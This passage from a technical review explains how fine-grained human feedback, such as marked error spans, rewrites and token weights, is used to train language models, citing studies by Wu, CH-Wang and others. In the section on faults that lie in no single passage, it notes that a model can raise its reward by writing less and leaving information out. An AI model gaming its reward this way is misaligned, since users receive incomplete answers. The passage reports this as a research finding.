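$$A_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\lambda^{t'-t}\big[r_{t'}+V(s_{t'+1})-V(s_{t'})\big]$$

The bracket measures how much better or worse step $t'$ turned out than the value model had predicted. Because $\lambda$ is slightly below 1, later differences count less. Training makes the token more likely if the signal is positive and less likely if it is negative.

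Suppose the value model predicts a correct answer. Without a mark, the program assigns a reward of 0.5 to a correct answer and −0.5 to an incorrect one, so the only prediction error is −1 at the last word. With a mark on the false clause, the program can assign 0.5 or −0.5 to each sentence. The error of −1 then occurs at the word "work", and the second sentence gets the reward the value model predicted. The table treats each word as one token and sets $\lambda$ to 0.95.

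| | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889," | "after ten years of work." | "It is 330 metres tall." |
|---|---|---|---|
| True? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average signal per word, without the mark | −0.53 | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| Average signal per word, with the mark | −0.68 | −0.90 | 0 |

Without the mark, the true sentence about the height gets the most blame, only because it comes last. With the mark, that sentence gets none, and the false clause gets a larger share. The opening clause still gets some because it came before the mistake, but this should average out over many answers that open the same way and continue correctly.

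A good value model could eventually learn to recognise the false clause from whole-answer rewards alone, and the two rows would then look much the same. This would take many answers, just as assigning credit from plain comparisons takes many clips.

### Rewards inside the answer

*Correct Me If You Can* (2020) used error marks that people had made on machine translations, whereas the closest earlier studies had only simulated such marks. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) then brought marks into reinforcement learning from human feedback.

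Fifteen paid workers read answers that T5-large, a small language model, had written to questions about Wikipedia passages. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, and statements that were false or that the passages didn't support. When an answer left out information, they marked the Wikipedia sentences that contained it. They also corrected each answer.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model judges every piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons, and the factual model judges every sentence. Both give +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The completeness model scores the answer as a whole. The reward at token $t$ is

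$$r_t=\sum_k\sum_j \mathbb 1(t=T^k_j)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the verdict of reward model $k$ on piece $j$ of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $T^k_j$ is the last token of that piece. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term penalises the model for drifting away from the one it started as.

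| | Starting model | Trained on preferences | Trained on marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces judged relevant | 51.3% | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Sentences judged factually correct | 74.9% | 78.1% | 81.6% |
| Completeness score | −0.053 | 0.101 | 0.139 |

The marks system's own reward models did this scoring, which favours that system. But people who checked answers to 200 questions also found that the marks system did better than preference training on all three kinds of error. On overall quality, they preferred its answer for 30.5% of the questions and the other answer for 24.5%, with ties on the rest. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 29% of the time.

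Workers spent about six minutes per question, either marking and correcting one answer or comparing all six pairs among four answers. Each kind of feedback therefore took roughly 285 hours for the 2,853 training questions. Marks rarely do at least as well as comparisons for equal human time, but they did here.

However, the baseline was weak. Its reward model, trained on 14,981 preferences, predicted new ones correctly only 57.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that long answers are hard to compare as wholes, which is plausible. The gain in completeness also came more from the corrections than from the marks, since the program used the corrected answers to work out which of two answers had left out less.

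The question-answering experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing where an error is from that of knowing what kind it is. Another experiment by Wu and colleagues tests the benefit of location alone. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, to avoid toxic text, using an existing program that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. One version received a single reward at the end of the text, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the amount by which that sentence had lowered the score. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, so the two versions differ only in when the reward arrives. The sentence rewards cut toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the whole-text reward, and did so in fewer training steps. Knowing where the fault lies clearly helps learning, but here it saved computation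 rather than human feedback, since nobody marked any passages.

### Marks turned into rewrites

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) use marked passages to create better comparisons. Four annotators read pairs of long answers to demanding questions about a document. The answers came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The annotators marked passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. The 277 marked answers contain 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones.

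The same language model then rewrites each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model would replace "ten" with "two". Each version and the next form a training pair in which the later version is preferred.

The training objective belongs to the family of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, the basic DPO loss is

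$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of it from before training, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Each logarithm is a sum over the tokens of an answer, all with equal weight. In the Eiffel Tower pair, every term before "ten" or "two" is the same on both sides and cancels. The signal therefore concentrates on the changed word, with smaller effects on the words after it. Two independently written answers differ almost everywhere, so very little cancels. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO itself sometimes broke down on such similar pairs, and they trained on them with a variant called APO-down.

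People and an automatic judge compared the resulting models' answers to new questions. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess.

| Training pairs | Number | Rating by people | Rating by automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Whole-answer preferences | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first repair | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
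| Successive versions, random subset | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Successive versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The gap of 169 points between the last row and whole-answer preferences means people would prefer the marks model's answer about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is wide (51% to 81%) because the human ratings rest on 263 judgements about 40 questions. The gap was even larger with the automatic judge. Using all 1,303 pairs instead of 277 made little difference, so the number of pairs wasn't the main reason for the gain.

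Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers when they marked passages and chose, compared with 419 seconds when they only chose. Marking would therefore make up for the extra time if it reduced the number of queries by just 8%. If annotators had spent that time on more comparisons instead, they could have made about 300 rather than 277, which would hardly have closed the gap.

Marking added 36 seconds per pair, in which annotators made about ten marks and ticked forty reasons, or about 3.5 seconds for each mark with its reasons. Either marking replaced some of the thinking that a choice requires anyway, or the two timings aren't fully comparable. CH-Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation, because annotators had to read the question and both long answers closely whether or not they marked passages. As with robot videos, the advantage would be much smaller for short clips.

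The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the human marks. A language model that rewrote its answers without them might also have produced useful pairs, but CH-Wang and colleagues haven't tried this. The pairs were essential, because training the model only to imitate the rewrites left it no better than the original.

### Faults that lie in no single passage

In the study by Wu and colleagues, workers judged 75% of the answers incomplete. Workers can't mark missing information as a passage in the answer, so if only marked passages lower the reward, a language model can increase its reward by writing less. When Wu and colleagues removed the completeness reward, answers became about 8% shorter and the completeness score fell from 0.27 to 0.12.

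Omitted content can't be marked in a translation, but translators can mark the untranslated words in the source text. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement between annotators by F1, which is 0 if their marks never match and 1 if they always do. Agreement was 0.36 for omissions and 0.37 for mistranslations. Wu and colleagues' workers could likewise mark sentences in the Wikipedia passages.

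An open question usually has no such source text that lists everything a good answer should contain, but omissions still matter to readers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts who judged answers about scholarly papers raised some form of incompleteness without prompting. In one example, the answer left out the main limitation of a method. The annotators in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) therefore label whether the whole response omits relevant information and describe in their own words what is missing.

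Another solution is to have the model rewrite the marked passage. CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators tick "It feels generic or incomplete" for a passage, and the language model can then add the missing content there. A negative reward on the same passage would discourage what the model wrote without showing it what to add.

### Where a fault begins and ends

Annotators often disagree about which words to mark. Almaghout and colleagues report an F1 of only 0.51 between human annotators of translations, even when an overlap of a single character counts as a match. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports 0.34 between two groups marking errors in summaries, and 0.20 when a match also required the same error type. CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement on exact passages, compared with moderate agreement on which answer was better. They point out that nobody asked annotators to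 mark everything, so a missing mark doesn't necessarily mean disagreement.

Some of the disagreement is only about where a marked passage should start and end. *Enoki* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements, observes that people often mark a whole phrase that contains the error instead of the few wrong words. In the Eiffel Tower answer, one person might mark "ten", another "after ten years of work" and a third the whole sentence. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked about 79 words at a time on average, so their highlights often covered several sentences.

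How much this matters depends on how the training program uses the marks. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on exact boundaries, but two workers agreed about relevance on 83% of sentence pieces, where chance would give about 50%, and about facts on 92% of sentences. Their program therefore extends each factual mark to the full sentence, so all three versions of the Eiffel Tower mark have the same effect. This also counts the true opening clause as false, because it is in the same sentence as the false one. Exact boundaries also matter less when a language model rewrites the answer, because it may edit outside the marked words.

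Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, deal with loose boundaries in the loss itself. They train translation models directly on professional translators' marks, without a reward model. If $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to each token of a marked passage, the loss for that passage is

$$L_{\text{span}}=-\log\Big(1-\prod_t p_t\Big)$$

This loss falls when the model becomes less likely to write the passage as a whole, whichever word changes. The gradient on the network's score for each written token is proportional to $1-p_t$, so the scores of words that the model was almost certain to write barely change. Suppose the model gave "ten" a probability of 0.5 and the other four words of the false clause 0.9 each. "Ten" then gets five times the gradient of any other word, although the annotator marked all five. The loss works less well if the model was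 confident about the wrong word, because that word then gets a very small gradient.

The program also ignores everything after the first error, since later words may depend on that error. In tests on English–German and Chinese–English translation, the method produced better translations than DPO trained on whole-output pairs from the same marked data. The advantage therefore came from using the positions of the errors rather than from additional human feedback.

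None of these methods corrects marks on passages that contain no error. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) examined 2,524 passages that people had marked as unsupported and an automatic detector had missed entirely. A language model attributed 64% of these misses to mistakes by the human annotators. That figure depends on the language model's judgement, but it suggests that checking marks carefully is worth part of the annotation budget. Almaghout and colleagues cite one study in which showing annotators suggested marks cut annotation time by up to 12%, and another in which it cut the budget by 24% by filtering out passages without errors.

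### Weights that a model infers

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) argues that people can't mark enough text for modern training. CH-Wang and colleagues found that marking added very little time, which weakens this objection where people already compare long answers. The objection is stronger where language models have replaced human judges altogether.

A language model can also make the marks. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o criticises a summary and picks out up to two good and two poor phrases, which a program converts into rewards for individual tokens. Such marks reflect the language model's judgments, which may differ from what the system's users want. In Almaghout and colleagues' tests, the best language model's marks on translations matched human marks with an F1 of 0.44, not far below the 0.51 between people. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models, so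 today's strongest models might do better.

Other methods assign an importance weight to every token without marking any as good or bad. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) has a language model judge which of two answers is better and takes the weights from the model's attention as it compares them. These weights replace the equal token weights in the DPO sum. As with Preference Transformer, high attention doesn't guarantee that a token decided the model's judgement, let alone that it would have decided a person's.

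Token weights can also come from the model being trained. DPO implies a reward for each token, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and a program could treat tokens with large rewards as important. *Se-DPO* (2026) found that the set of tokens this measure picks out changes considerably between early and late training, so weights fixed early become outdated. It also cites evidence that the measure can give too much weight to punctuation and line breaks. If a person marks "ten years" as false, that mark stays the same however the model changes.

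*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) shows that whole-answer training can lead to badly placed rewards. The researchers trained three versions of a model that describes X-rays, each with a different objective: DPO, MMedPO (also a whole-answer objective), and their own finer-grained FIRE-MPO. For each correct report, they recorded which version gave the most reward to the medical words. If the objective made no difference, each version would come first about a third of the time. DPO came first on 14% of reports and MMedPO on 27%, which leaves about 59% for FIRE-MPO. On non-medical words, such as "the image shows", DPO came first more often than either of the others.
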